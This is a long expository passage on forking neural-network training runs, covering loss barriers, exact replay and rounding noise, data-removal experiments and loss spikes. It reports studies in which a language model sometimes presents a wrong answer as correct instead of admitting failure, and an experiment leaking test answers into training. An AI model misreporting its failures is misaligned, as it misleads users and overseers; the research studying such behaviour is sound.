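Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment but compared the copies at many points during training as well as at the end. For VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if the nudge came by step 2,500 and the comparison came after that step. A comparison at step 2,000 would therefore have missed the effect of a nudge at step 500. An early nudge also made the two copies disagree about many test images later in training, and this disagreement followed much the same pattern as the barrier.

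Two networks can work the same way and still have a high barrier between them. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged but rearranges its weights, so averaging the original with the reordered version could give a useless network. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by matching the neurons of the two copies as well as they could before averaging them, but the barriers did not fall. Copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal responses to the same images. A better matching method might still lower the barriers, but the team thinks this unlikely, because the same method does lower barriers between networks that started from different random weights.

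### When more training makes a network less stable

These results suggest that networks become steadily harder to divert as they train. Kwok and colleagues found an exception in fine-tuning, where a network pretrained on one task trains further on another. Image classifiers still followed this pattern. A ResNet-50 forked during fine-tuning was much more stable if it had more pretraining, and from late checkpoints small nudges produced almost no barrier.

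With language models, the pattern sometimes reversed. The team fine-tuned MultiBERT from published checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when the team fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original text that it becomes brittle when the task changes, but they did not test this.

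How far a checkpoint's branches spread depends partly on the training after the fork, so the checkpoint alone does not determine whether the outcome is settled.

### Forks in the middle of reinforcement learning

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used forks to study when training settles whether a language model admits failure. Their main task, Countdown, gives the model four numbers to combine arithmetically to reach a target. A program can check the answer exactly. When the model fails, it may say so, stop without comment or present a wrong answer as correct.

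The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first trained on examples that included honest reports of failure. It then went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it generated its own attempts and the training program reinforced the successful ones. The reward depended on success at the task, not on whether the model admitted failing. Random choices matter more here than in ordinary training, because the model learns from text it generated partly by chance.

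Across 20 complete runs, the model ended up solving between 34 and 49 per cent of problems, but admitting anywhere from 26 to 90 per cent of its failures. A run's admission rate at step 150, halfway through, poorly predicted its rate at step 300 (rank correlation 0.14). Checkpoints alone cannot establish whether the behaviour was still open at the halfway point, because each run could already have been heading for a fixed rate that it had not yet reached, much as ResNet-20 was bound for a particular region while it still misclassified a quarter of its images.

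Feng and colleagues restored the full training state at step 150 and continued training from there ten times. Every branch got the same problems in the same order, and only the random numbers used to generate the model's attempts differed. Repeating a branch with the same random numbers reproduced it exactly, even on another machine. By step 300, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 11 to 88 per cent across the ten branches, so in that run the behaviour was not settled at the halfway point.

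This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The standard deviation among the ten branches was 27 percentage points, compared with a median of 10 across all eight tests. Ability was not fully settled in this test either, since the branches solved between 46 and 72 per cent of a separate set of 100 problems.

The eight tests came from four parent runs, each forked at step 150 and again at step 240. The behaviour was admitting failure in two of the parents and, in the other two, producing a neutral sentence that the earlier examples had attached to failures. The table gives the range over ten branches, measured at step 300.

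| Parent run and behaviour | Forked at step 150 | Forked at step 240 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, admission | 56–91% | 61–87% |
| Second run, admission | 11–88% | 18–53% |
| Third run, neutral sentence | 64–97% | 67–86% |
| Fourth run, neutral sentence | 31–93% | 65–91% |

All four ranges are narrower for the later fork, which is consistent with the behaviours gradually settling. But the later branches had 60 steps to diverge, while the earlier ones had 150. The table includes no equal-time control like the one Frankle and colleagues used, so the narrowing may only reflect the shorter time to diverge.

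Feng and colleagues think that admission varies so much because training does little to determine it. They tested this idea with the phrase "Thanks for the question", which did not affect the reward. In one set of runs, half of the initial examples contained the phrase, with no rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. In another set, every prompt carried a visible marker, A or B, and the examples used the phrase only with A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. In this second set, the clear rule in the examples had largely settled the behaviour before reinforcement learning began.

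The team could also make admission more settled by changing the training after the fork. They added a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour on failed attempts. They trained ten parent runs with this penalty to step 150, then continued each one four times with the penalty and four times without it. Among branches of the same parent, the standard deviation of admission rates was about half as large with the penalty as without it. When parents had trained without the penalty, adding it at the fork had no clearly established effect on the spread.

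Three runs each with Gemma and Phi, two other families of language model, did not show such a wide spread.

### Settled by which measure?

The same forks can show that one outcome is settled while another is still open. ResNet-20 is settled from step 2,000 as measured by the loss barrier, but its final weights are still open at that step. When two copies were forked there, the distance between their final weights was more than half the distance a network moves over the whole of training.

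The networks' answers matter more, and these were not settled either. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that the two finished copies classified differently. For full-sized networks, they found no relationship between this number and the barrier. Copies forked after the network became stable generally differed on about as many images as copies forked earlier. So when they report that the outcome is determined after 3 per cent of training, they mean the region in which the run ends, and chance still affects which images the finished network gets wrong.

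Two networks can share a region and still give different answers because error is an average over all the images. For example, both can get 92 per cent of the images right but fail on different ones. If every blend of the two also gets 92 per cent right, the barrier between them is zero, even if the blends fail on other images. Kwok and colleagues also found that copies with no barrier between them still differed in their internal responses.

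In heavily pruned networks, the two measures did agree. Copies of a pruned ResNet-20 forked at the start disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, and copies forked once it was stable disagreed on about 350. Better accuracy explains part of the fall, since networks that make fewer errors have fewer chances to disagree. But disagreements also fell as a share of the maximum possible at each level of accuracy, from 50 to 21 per cent. Researchers have to check for each kind of network whether the barrier is related to behaviour.

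A high barrier may be more informative than a low one. Barez and colleagues describe a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two trained networks work by different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after reordering their neurons. The conjecture doesn't imply that networks joined by such a path work in the same way.

Language models show a similar gap between average performance and individual answers. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers slightly altered one component of a checkpoint, then trained the original and altered versions as separate branches on the same batches. After a short period of training, the branches differed in a large share of their top predictions, while their loss and overall accuracy stayed close. The differences grew mainly in short stretches of training, and the pattern recurred with other seeds and another model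 size. Stronger damping of the updates kept the branches closer together but raised the loss.

To find out when a model's honesty was settled, a researcher therefore has to measure honesty in the branches. Neither stable accuracy nor a low barrier between branches can substitute for that measurement. The answer applies only to the kind of disturbance the researcher tried and the training that followed.

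Embryologists qualify their claims about cell fate in a similar way. They call a cell specified if it develops into its usual type in a neutral environment such as a culture dish, and determined if it does so even after they move it to another part of the embryo. A cell can be specified without being determined. Sister-cell experiments likewise show only whether a fate withstands the particular change of surroundings the researchers made.

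## Can a run be replayed exactly?

A researcher can restore a run's full training state, fix the seed, supply the same data and still end up with a different network. This usually happens because computers round the result of almost every addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Training consists largely of long sums, and fast hardware does not always add the numbers in the same order.

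Experiments by Truong and by Feng and colleagues showed that a run can be replayed exactly, but this takes deliberate effort and usually slows training. Researchers who can't replay a run exactly can instead repeat the control branch several times, which supports only some causal claims.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The format called double precision keeps about 16. It can store 10¹⁶ exactly, but the nearest numbers it can store on either side are 2 away. Adding 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 in two different orders therefore gives two different answers:

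(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In the first line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. In the second, the computer adds −10¹⁶ and 1 first. It cannot store the exact sum, so it rounds to −10¹⁶ and the 1 is lost.

Neural networks usually train in number formats with fewer digits than this, but the error in any one operation is still small. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in the output of one operation.

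Most neural networks are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. To add a long list of numbers, a GPU gives each of its processors part of the list. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works when a GPU computes gradients for attention, the component of a language model that relates words to each other. In the usual fast method, each processor adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which they finish varies from run to run, so the results are added in a different order and rounded differently.

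The order of addition can also change with the hardware. A different model of GPU may divide the numbers differently, and a larger cluster gives each GPU a smaller part of the batch. As Summers and Dinneen point out, researchers can switch this noise off, but they can't control it by fixing the seed, because the order of a sum doesn't come from a random-number generator.

### How far replays drift apart

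To see how much this noise matters, Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10 with every seed fixed, so that only cuDNN, a library of GPU operations, could vary from run to run. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.23 when only the starting weights varied. Pairs of networks trained from the same seeds disagreed on 10.5 per cent of test images, and pairs with different starting weights on 10.7 per cent. The size of the original difference hardly mattered because small differences grow during training, as Kwok and colleagues later found when they changed a single weight. Final accuracy varied nearly as much when the first 50 of 500 epochs were exactly repeatable and noise entered only after that.

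Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found that hardware and software noise caused substantial disagreement between runs, though somewhat less than random seeds did. In ImageNet classifiers trained with fixed seeds, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, but predictions for individual images and accuracy on particular classes varied much more. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy varied most for the groups with the fewest positive examples. Measurements of a rare behaviour are therefore likely to be noisier than overall accuracy would suggest.

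Nadkarni and colleagues also got different results when they repeated short stretches of training for OLMo 2, a family of open language models. They attribute the differences to spreading the work across several GPUs.

Their control results show that the parent run can be a misleading comparison. They tested the replays on multiple-choice questions that the model had first answered correctly at the end of the stretch, so an exact replay would have got every question right. On three sets of questions and two sizes of model, the unaltered replays averaged between 78 and 90 per cent, with a standard deviation among three replays of 0.8 to 4.9 points. Some newly correct answers were probably due partly to luck, which the replays did not repeat. Comparing an altered branch with the parent run would therefore have overstated the effect of the alteration by 10 to 22 points.

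The effect of rounding can be much larger in reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues changed only how the program divided each batch into smaller parts before adding up their gradients, which would make no difference with exact arithmetic. They tried six ways of dividing the batch, with the same seed and data schedule. The share of its failures that the trained model admitted ranged from 19 to 85 per cent, while the share of problems it solved ranged only from 33 to 46 per cent. When the team repeated one of these configurations, all five runs matched bit for bit.

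Pretraining runs that shared a seed were only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared the refusal profiles of billion-weight models, meaning how often each model declined each harmful request. The profiles correlated at 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run, 0.844 for reruns from the same seed and 0.814 for runs from different seeds.

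### What an exact replay requires

A bitwise-identical replay has to repeat every operation that affects the weights. It normally requires:

- the full training state, including the random-number state, with every part saved at the same step;
- the same batches, divided among the GPUs in the same way;
- deterministic kernels, meaning versions of the GPU's small programs that always add numbers in the same order;
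- a fixed order for combining results from different GPUs;
- the same model of GPU and the same software versions.

Small experiments can be easy to replay exactly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that using the same seeds for starting weights, data order and image distortions produced identical image classifiers every time.

Truong took more precautions with the small transformers that learned modular addition, training them on a single GPU with deterministic kernels and a setting that stopped the program if an operation had no deterministic version. Each pair of branches used a sequence of batches prepared in advance. The bit-for-bit comparison of control branches confirmed that these settings worked.

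Fixed seeds cannot prevent one branch from changing the starting point of the next. After a program restores a checkpoint, the new branch may still use the same memory as the saved copy, and training the branch would then overwrite that copy. Truong therefore also checked that each branch shared no memory with its checkpoint.

Exact replay also saved disk space. Truong first trained each network without saving checkpoints, recording a fingerprint of its state every 100 steps. After choosing which steps to study, Truong retrained the network from the same seed and saved checkpoints only at those steps. The program stopped if a fingerprint didn't match the one from the first run.

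Deterministic settings usually work only on one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), networks trained on different types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, built a training system that gives identical results on different hardware. Fixing the order of sums was not enough, because chips also differ in other ways:

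- Some calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two.
- Some replace the very smallest numbers with zero.
- Different chips can turn the same seed into different random numbers.

The team made every chip follow the same rule in each case. Their system also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. It keeps the data in the same order no matter how many GPUs it uses.

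They used this system to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 GPUs. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps and fingerprints for checking each step. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary computer and check the result, but replaying the whole run this way would take too long. An outside researcher with enough computing power could therefore fork the run and get a control branch that matches the original exactly.

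*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic training as a way to find the causes of sudden jumps in loss. In attention, each processor keeps its own running total, and the GPU adds these totals in a fixed order so the result is the same each time.

Exact replay can be slow because processors have to wait their turn to add their results. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by reordering the processors' work, which made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. The figures in the table are not directly comparable, since some cover a single operation and others a whole training run.

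| Source | What repeats exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Operations in cuDNN | About 15% in speed |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Image classifiers on several types of GPU | Up to 746% overhead |
| Qiang and colleagues | Attention gradients, before the improved schedule | Up to 37.9% less throughput |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training and use of a large language model | "Minimal" |
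| Donaghy and colleagues | Training across different kinds of hardware | About five times slower |

These results suggest that the noise in Nadkarni and colleagues' replays, which they call irreducible, depended on their software and could have been removed, though training would have been slower.

### When part of the training state is missing

A branch that starts from published weights alone begins with AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square at zero, which changes its first steps. AdamW normally corrects for this starting point, so after one batch with gradient g, the corrected averages are g and g². Apart from weight decay, each weight then moves by the learning rate times g/√g², which is the full learning rate in one direction or the other. In an uninterrupted run, gradients from successive batches partly cancel in the first average, so most weights move less.

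The disturbance is larger if the program restores the optimiser's step counter but not its averages. AdamW then applies almost no correction for starting at zero. With β values of 0.9 and 0.999, the first move is about

(1 − 0.9) / √(1 − 0.999) ≈ 3.2

times the learning rate.

Mitra considers three ways to restart when the current averages are missing. The program can set them to zero and raise the learning rate gradually, reuse an older copy, or scale down the older copy's values according to how long the interruption lasted. Each may produce a usable network, but none reproduces the original run's next step.

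A complete checkpoint can also be wrong if the program saved its parts at different steps, because the run was never in that combined state. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the error in the next AdamW update can be about as large as a normal update. The software loads such a checkpoint without warning, and the damage may not show until many steps later.

If a branch doesn't restore its place in the shuffled data, it may start again from the beginning. It then repeats some examples and misses others, so the researcher has unintentionally changed the training data. A step number alone may not be enough to restore the place. Donaghy and colleagues save the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and any text left over from the last batch.

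Researchers who have at least one complete checkpoint can test how much each part matters. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend forking the run, carrying the part over in one branch and resetting or changing it in the other. They suggest choosing the length of the intervention to match how long the part's influence lasts:

- For an optimiser average, this is one or two half-lives, or roughly 700 to 1,400 steps when β is 0.999.
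- For data order, it is often one pass through the data.
- Some methods keep a queue of recent examples. If the queue holds K items and takes in B new ones at each step, its contents turn over in about K/B steps.

If resetting part of the training state changes the result no more than repeating the control branch, the experiment probably doesn't need that part, at least for that measure and horizon. Batch normalisation needs separate attention because resetting its running averages just before a test can change the score even when the weights are identical.

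### What repeated control branches can establish

One objection to inexact forks is that they have no true counterfactual. No branch repeats the parent run's exact rounding errors, so a difference between two branches might come from rounding instead of the deliberate change. The objection holds for an experiment with only one branch of each kind, but running several of each largely answers it for claims about averages.

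Take the invented example of the model that learns to convert temperatures. Suppose the researcher runs the control branch five times, and it gets 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63 questions right. Nothing was deliberately changed between these runs, so their spread is the noise floor. Five branches without the cookery pages get 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24. The averages are 60 and 21, and the standard deviation is about 2.2 in each group. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

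√(2.2²/5 + 2.2²/5) ≈ 1.4.

The effect of 39 questions is far larger than this. If the altered branches had averaged 58, the difference of 2 could easily have been chance. With 20 branches of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.7, and the same difference would be fairly clear. This applies Holland's statistical approach to copies of one network.

Experiments still need to be repeated even when replay is exact. In a fully deterministic experiment, repeated control branches are identical, so the noise floor appears to be zero and any difference exceeds it. But replacing the cookery pages also changes the rounding in every later step, so the difference between the branches combines the effect of losing those pages with the effect any trivial change might have had. Feng and colleagues' results show that this second effect can be large. A researcher can estimate it by adding branches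 with an irrelevant change, such as replacing a few pages unrelated to temperature, or by repeating each pair with new random numbers, as Truong did.

Averages across runs are enough to support a claim that a change makes an outcome more or less likely, such as "training on these pages makes the model more likely to learn the conversion", but they often can't show that one particular run would have gone differently.

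A model might learn some behaviour under 90 of 100 possible sequences of training noise if its data include certain examples, but under only 40 if they don't. Removing the examples must then prevent the behaviour in at least 90 − 40 = 50 sequences. The number can't exceed 60, because only 60 sequences lack the behaviour when the examples are removed. So if a model trained with the examples has the behaviour, the chance that it would have lacked it without them is between 50/90 and 60/90, or 56 to 67 per cent.

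More branches would give better estimates of the 90 and the 40, but they could not show whether this model was one of those that would have changed. An exact replay with the examples removed could show that. Exactness also matters when auditing whether a developer trained a model on the declared data and nothing else, since a few undisclosed examples might have an effect too small to distinguish from the noise.

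Exact replay matters less when the outcome is more predictable. If many control branches all develop a behaviour and equally many altered branches never do, the same alteration would almost certainly have prevented the behaviour in the original run.

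## What do forks with altered data show about where a behaviour comes from?

A language model may correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, and its training text may contain many pages that mention both. To test whether it learned the fact from those pages, a researcher can fork the training run before the model can answer correctly and replace the pages in one branch. If the model in that branch still learns the fact, those pages weren't necessary. If it doesn't, the pages made a difference, unless replacing them also removed something else that mattered.

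### Removing the documents that mention a fact

Nadkarni and colleagues ran this experiment on two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Each of their facts has a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, "capital city" and Paris. The model reads "The capital city of France is" and answers correctly if it gives Paris a higher probability than any other object on a list. The set covers 12 relations and about 9,000 facts. The experiment goes as follows:

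1. Choose two checkpoints and list the facts the model learned between them. A fact counts as learned if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, got it right at the second of the two, and kept getting it right until a much later one. The last condition screens out lucky answers.
2. Search the text that the model read between the two checkpoints for documents that contain both the subject and the object of a chosen fact.
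3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones of the same length, taken from the next stretch of training.
4. Restore the first checkpoint with its optimiser state and train through the altered stretch, keeping everything else in its original order. Do this five times, because even identical replays of these models vary.
5. Compare the results with replays on the original text, both for the chosen facts and for all the other facts, which serve as controls.

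The team did this for two stretches of each model's early training. They also ran a more drastic version that replaced every document mentioning either the subject or the object. The table gives the size of each change.

| Model and steps | Facts chosen | Documents with both names | Share of text | Documents with either name | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 116–121 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
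| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 362–367 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Replacing the documents that the search had matched to both names lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, so those documents contributed to the learning. But accuracy stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer for each relation. The model had got all the chosen facts wrong at the start of each stretch, so it learned many of them without reading any of the matched documents in that stretch.

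Replacing the documents that named either the subject or the object removed the learning completely. So documents that named only one of them must also have helped, at least when the others were missing. Some may have stated the fact in other words, since the search looked for exact names and would miss a page that calls Paris "the French capital" without using the word "France". The model might also have connected two documents, one placing the Louvre in Paris and another placing it in France. Or it might have partly learned the fact from earlier text and needed only a little more exposure to the names.

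However, the earlier text cannot have been enough by itself. Both versions of the experiment started from the same checkpoint, so the model had already trained on the same documents in each, but it did not learn the facts in the drastic version.

Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. For facts that the model had learned one stretch later, they moved the documents with both names into the current stretch, replacing unrelated ones. This changed between 1.3 and 9.9 per cent of documents. Accuracy on these facts rose well above both the unaltered replays and the baseline, so the documents could make the model learn the facts earlier. Accuracy did not reach 100 per cent, although the original model got all these facts right at the next checkpoint. Something else in the next stretch, or more training, must have helped the model learn the rest.

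Removing documents from the training data tests whether a behaviour needs them, while adding them tests whether they are enough to produce it, in both cases given the rest of the data. If two sets of documents contain the same fact, a model might still learn it when either set is removed, because the other set can teach it. A removal experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the documents played no part.

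### Facts that the model cannot have seen before

A researcher can never be sure how much a model learned about a real fact before the fork. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by generating passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon, and inserting them into the training of earlier OLMo models. They resumed training from three checkpoints of each model, restored the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and otherwise used OLMo's own training data.

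In one version, the model trained on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another it trained on a different paraphrase each time, and in a third it trained on the passage only once. After every step, the team tested the model on 1,800 incomplete sentences and measured the log probability it assigned to each correct ending. Some of these sentences repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased one, and some required the model to combine several.

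That probability jumped after each reading and then declined until the next. The jump took several steps to peak because the optimiser's running average carries each gradient into later updates. The gains were largest for repeated sentences and smallest for combinations. Exact repetition produced bigger jumps than paraphrase but faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the gains from the two were similar. The share of the gain that remained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled.

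Chang and colleagues conclude that models learn a fact by accumulating small gains, each of which is partly lost before the next. If the fact appears too rarely, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

This pattern could explain why recent documents were only part of the cause for OLMo 2. Nadkarni and colleagues counted a fact as learned when the right answer rose to first place on the list. An answer already close to first place would need only a few documents to reach it, while one further down would need many. The documents in the final stretch may have completed a rise that began long before.

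### Finding the documents for harder questions

Many questions have no pair of names to search for. To test these, Nadkarni and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from SciQ and OpenBookQA, which cover school science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They ranked the documents in a stretch of training by how well each matched a question and its answer, then replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question with poorly matching documents. They ranked documents both by keyword search, which scores them by the words they share with the question, and by embedding search, which uses a neural network to compare meaning.

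The table shows the percentage of newly learned questions that the models got right, averaged over three branches of each kind. The baselines are between 25 and 28 per cent.

| Questions | Model | Unaltered replays | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
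| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

Every replacement lowered average accuracy, and most of the drops were far larger than the variation between replays. The smallest drop, 3.8 points for the 1B model on MMLU, is too uncertain to rely on with only three branches of each kind. Accuracy stayed well above the baseline in every case.

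Part of the reason may be that the searches did not find the right documents. The team used GPT-5 to rate a sample of the best matches, and only 10 to 61 per cent were rated as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and the search method. For instance, a page about the differences between reptiles and amphibians matched a question about what herpetologists study but didn't answer it. One of the researchers rated a smaller sample by hand, and those ratings agreed moderately well with GPT-5's.

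Keyword search found relevant documents more often than embedding search, and replacing its matches had a larger effect. This is consistent with the models learning the answers from documents that contained them. But keyword search also selected longer documents, so replacing its matches changed more of the text in all six comparisons. For SciQ and the 1B model, it changed 18.9 per cent of the text, compared with 10.3 per cent for embedding search. Some of the extra effect may therefore come from changing more text, not from the documents' relevance.

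### When an edit changes too much

Replacing 44 per cent of the documents in a stretch of training removes some facts, but it also means the model trains on fewer long articles, sees some words less often and gets less practice with whatever else those documents contained. This is a serious objection to the result above, the complete loss of learning when every document with either name was removed.

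Nadkarni and colleagues measured how far each edit shifted the overall frequencies of words and word fragments, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Removing the documents with both names shifted them by 0.003 to 0.017. Removing those with either name shifted them by 0.047 to 0.096, about five to sixteen times as much in the same stretch of training.

One remedy is to make the replacement as similar as possible to the original except in the respect under test. The team matched length, and more than 96 per cent of the replacements contained exactly as many word fragments as the originals. In a further test, they also matched subject matter, so the model might read about another country and its capital instead of a page that mentioned Paris and France. This had a similar effect to substituting an unrelated page, which suggests that the particular pair of names mattered and counts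 against the idea that the model had only lost general practice at naming capitals.

The control facts test whether the edit damaged the model generally. If it had, accuracy on those facts should have fallen too, but it hardly changed. However, the controls include every fact outside the chosen group, many of which the model had known for longer or didn't know at all. A newly learned fact is probably easier to disrupt than an established one, and accuracy can't fall on a fact that the model already gets wrong. A stricter control would use facts that the model learned in the same stretch of training from documents the researcher didn't change. Another would replace the same number of documents at random and test the chosen facts.

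Researchers can also vary the size of the edit. If removing a tenth, a quarter and half of the relevant documents produces steadily larger effects, while removing equal numbers of irrelevant ones has no effect, general disruption is unlikely to be the explanation. The two versions of the fact experiment do this crudely, but they differ in kind as well as size, since one removes documents with both names and the other adds documents with only one.

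The smallest edits change individual words. Nadkarni and colleagues used such an edit to study gender bias. They measured bias with WinoBias, a test made up of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", each paired with a sentence that differs only in the pronoun. The task is to identify which person the pronoun refers to. Bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype about jobs and those that contradict it.

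The team chose sentence pairs on which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They found documents mentioning those professions in the training data leading up to the checkpoint where the model showed this bias, and switched the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender. The edits affected between 4.5 and 12.1 per cent of documents but at most 0.7 per cent of the text, so length, topic and nearly all the wording stayed the same. Bias fell in both the 1B and 7B models, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female, and it fell more in the 1B model. The evidence for the 7B model is weaker because it rests on only 29 sentence pairs of one type and 18 of the other.

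Pythia's developers reached a similar result in 2023, when they swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in training to see how this affected gender bias. Nadkarni and colleagues present their result as confirmation that the method works in a newer family of models and in the middle of pretraining.

Even an edit this small changes more than one thing. The team switched pronouns in documents that mentioned a profession, whether or not the pronouns referred to the person doing the job. The models might have learned from sentences that linked a pronoun to the profession, or from the general mix of pronouns in documents about that kind of work. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add a branch that switches only the pronouns that refer to someone in the profession. The measure of bias also needs care, because the gap can close when the model does better on sentences that contradict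 the stereotype or when it does worse on sentences that fit it.

### When the data and the network act together

The forks described so far start from the same checkpoint and train on different data. Varying the checkpoint as well can show whether the effect of the data depends on the state of the network.

Engineers at Google did something like this in 2022 while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. The loss occasionally jumped upwards, an event called a loss spike. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes dozens of these spikes, while *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports roughly 20. The engineers rewound to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped some 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had read just before and during it. The spike did not recur. When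 they later gave the skipped batches to the model in a different state, there was no spike either, which suggests that bad data alone was not the cause.

The results form a two-by-two table:

| | Network shortly before the spike | Network in a different state |
|---|---|---|
| Batches from around the spike | Spike | No spike |
| Other batches | No spike | Normally no spike |

If a spike counts as 1 and no spike as 0, reading those batches instead of others has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1 in the network shortly before the spike, and 0 − 0 = 0 in the other state. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction, and here it is 1. The spike cannot be split into, say, 60 per cent due to the data and 40 per cent due to the network, because changing either one prevents the whole spike. The batches caused the spike if the alternative is other batches in the same network, and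 the network's state caused it if the alternative is another state reading the same batches.

The weak point in this argument is that the engineers rewound the run and skipped the batches without a control branch that only rewound it. If the spike depended on small rounding differences, rewinding alone might have avoided it.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes reruns that come closer to such a control. During training, the loss of a model with 375 billion weights jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The system resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then rewound further, to step 196,000, and the new run passed the same point without a spike.

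The spike usually came back in the five repeats from the same checkpoint, so it was not a one-off accident of rounding. The longer rewind shows that it was not bound to happen from every earlier state. If all the attempts read the same batches, small differences that built up over 3,500 steps were enough to put the network in a state where those batches did not cause a spike. Rewinding can therefore sometimes prevent a spike without changing the data, which makes it harder to say what skipping the batches achieved for PaLM.

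The relief was also temporary, with new spikes appearing a few hundred steps later. The run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before a longer rewind let it continue past the spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found something similar in small models that they trained at high learning rates to provoke spikes. Their program skipped any batch with an abnormally high loss and restored an earlier optimiser state, but this only postponed the spikes. They conclude that the underlying instability lies in the weights and the optimiser state, and that filtering out the triggering batches does not remove it.

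The content of the data still affects how often spikes occur. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches with spikes often contained long repetitive sequences. The same sequence could set off a spike in one data order but not another, or in a large model but not a smaller one. Removing documents with many repetitions made spikes less frequent but did not eliminate them. Such text therefore seems to raise the risk of a spike, and the state of the network affects whether one occurs in a given case.

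Some developers now build this into their training systems. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a language model called Ling, whose training program skips any update that produces a spike and puts its data in a randomly chosen later batch. This makes sense only if the same data will probably be harmless when the network is in a different state.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a network vulnerable to spikes. Molybog and colleagues attribute it to the Adam optimiser, which they argue can enter a state where its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several mechanisms that produce spikes in simple models and treats the cause in large training runs as an open problem. The reruns can show that data and state act jointly, but they don't explain how.

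### Many experiments in one run

Nadkarni and colleagues altered only 150 to 500 steps at a time because retraining takes a lot of compute. Measuring the effect of some data over the whole of training would normally require a complete run. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) proposes putting many small experiments into the same run so that they share its compute.

They retrained the 1B version of OLMo 2 from the start for 100,000 steps, with ten experiments running at once. Together these changed 1.8 per cent of the training text. The original OLMo 2 model served as the control, since it had read the same data in the same order apart from the experiments. Some of the experiments were these:

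- The researchers leaked the answers to test questions into the training text. When the model read an answer 4 times, its score on those questions was inflated by about 1 percentage point. When it read an answer 144 times, the inflation was 19 points.
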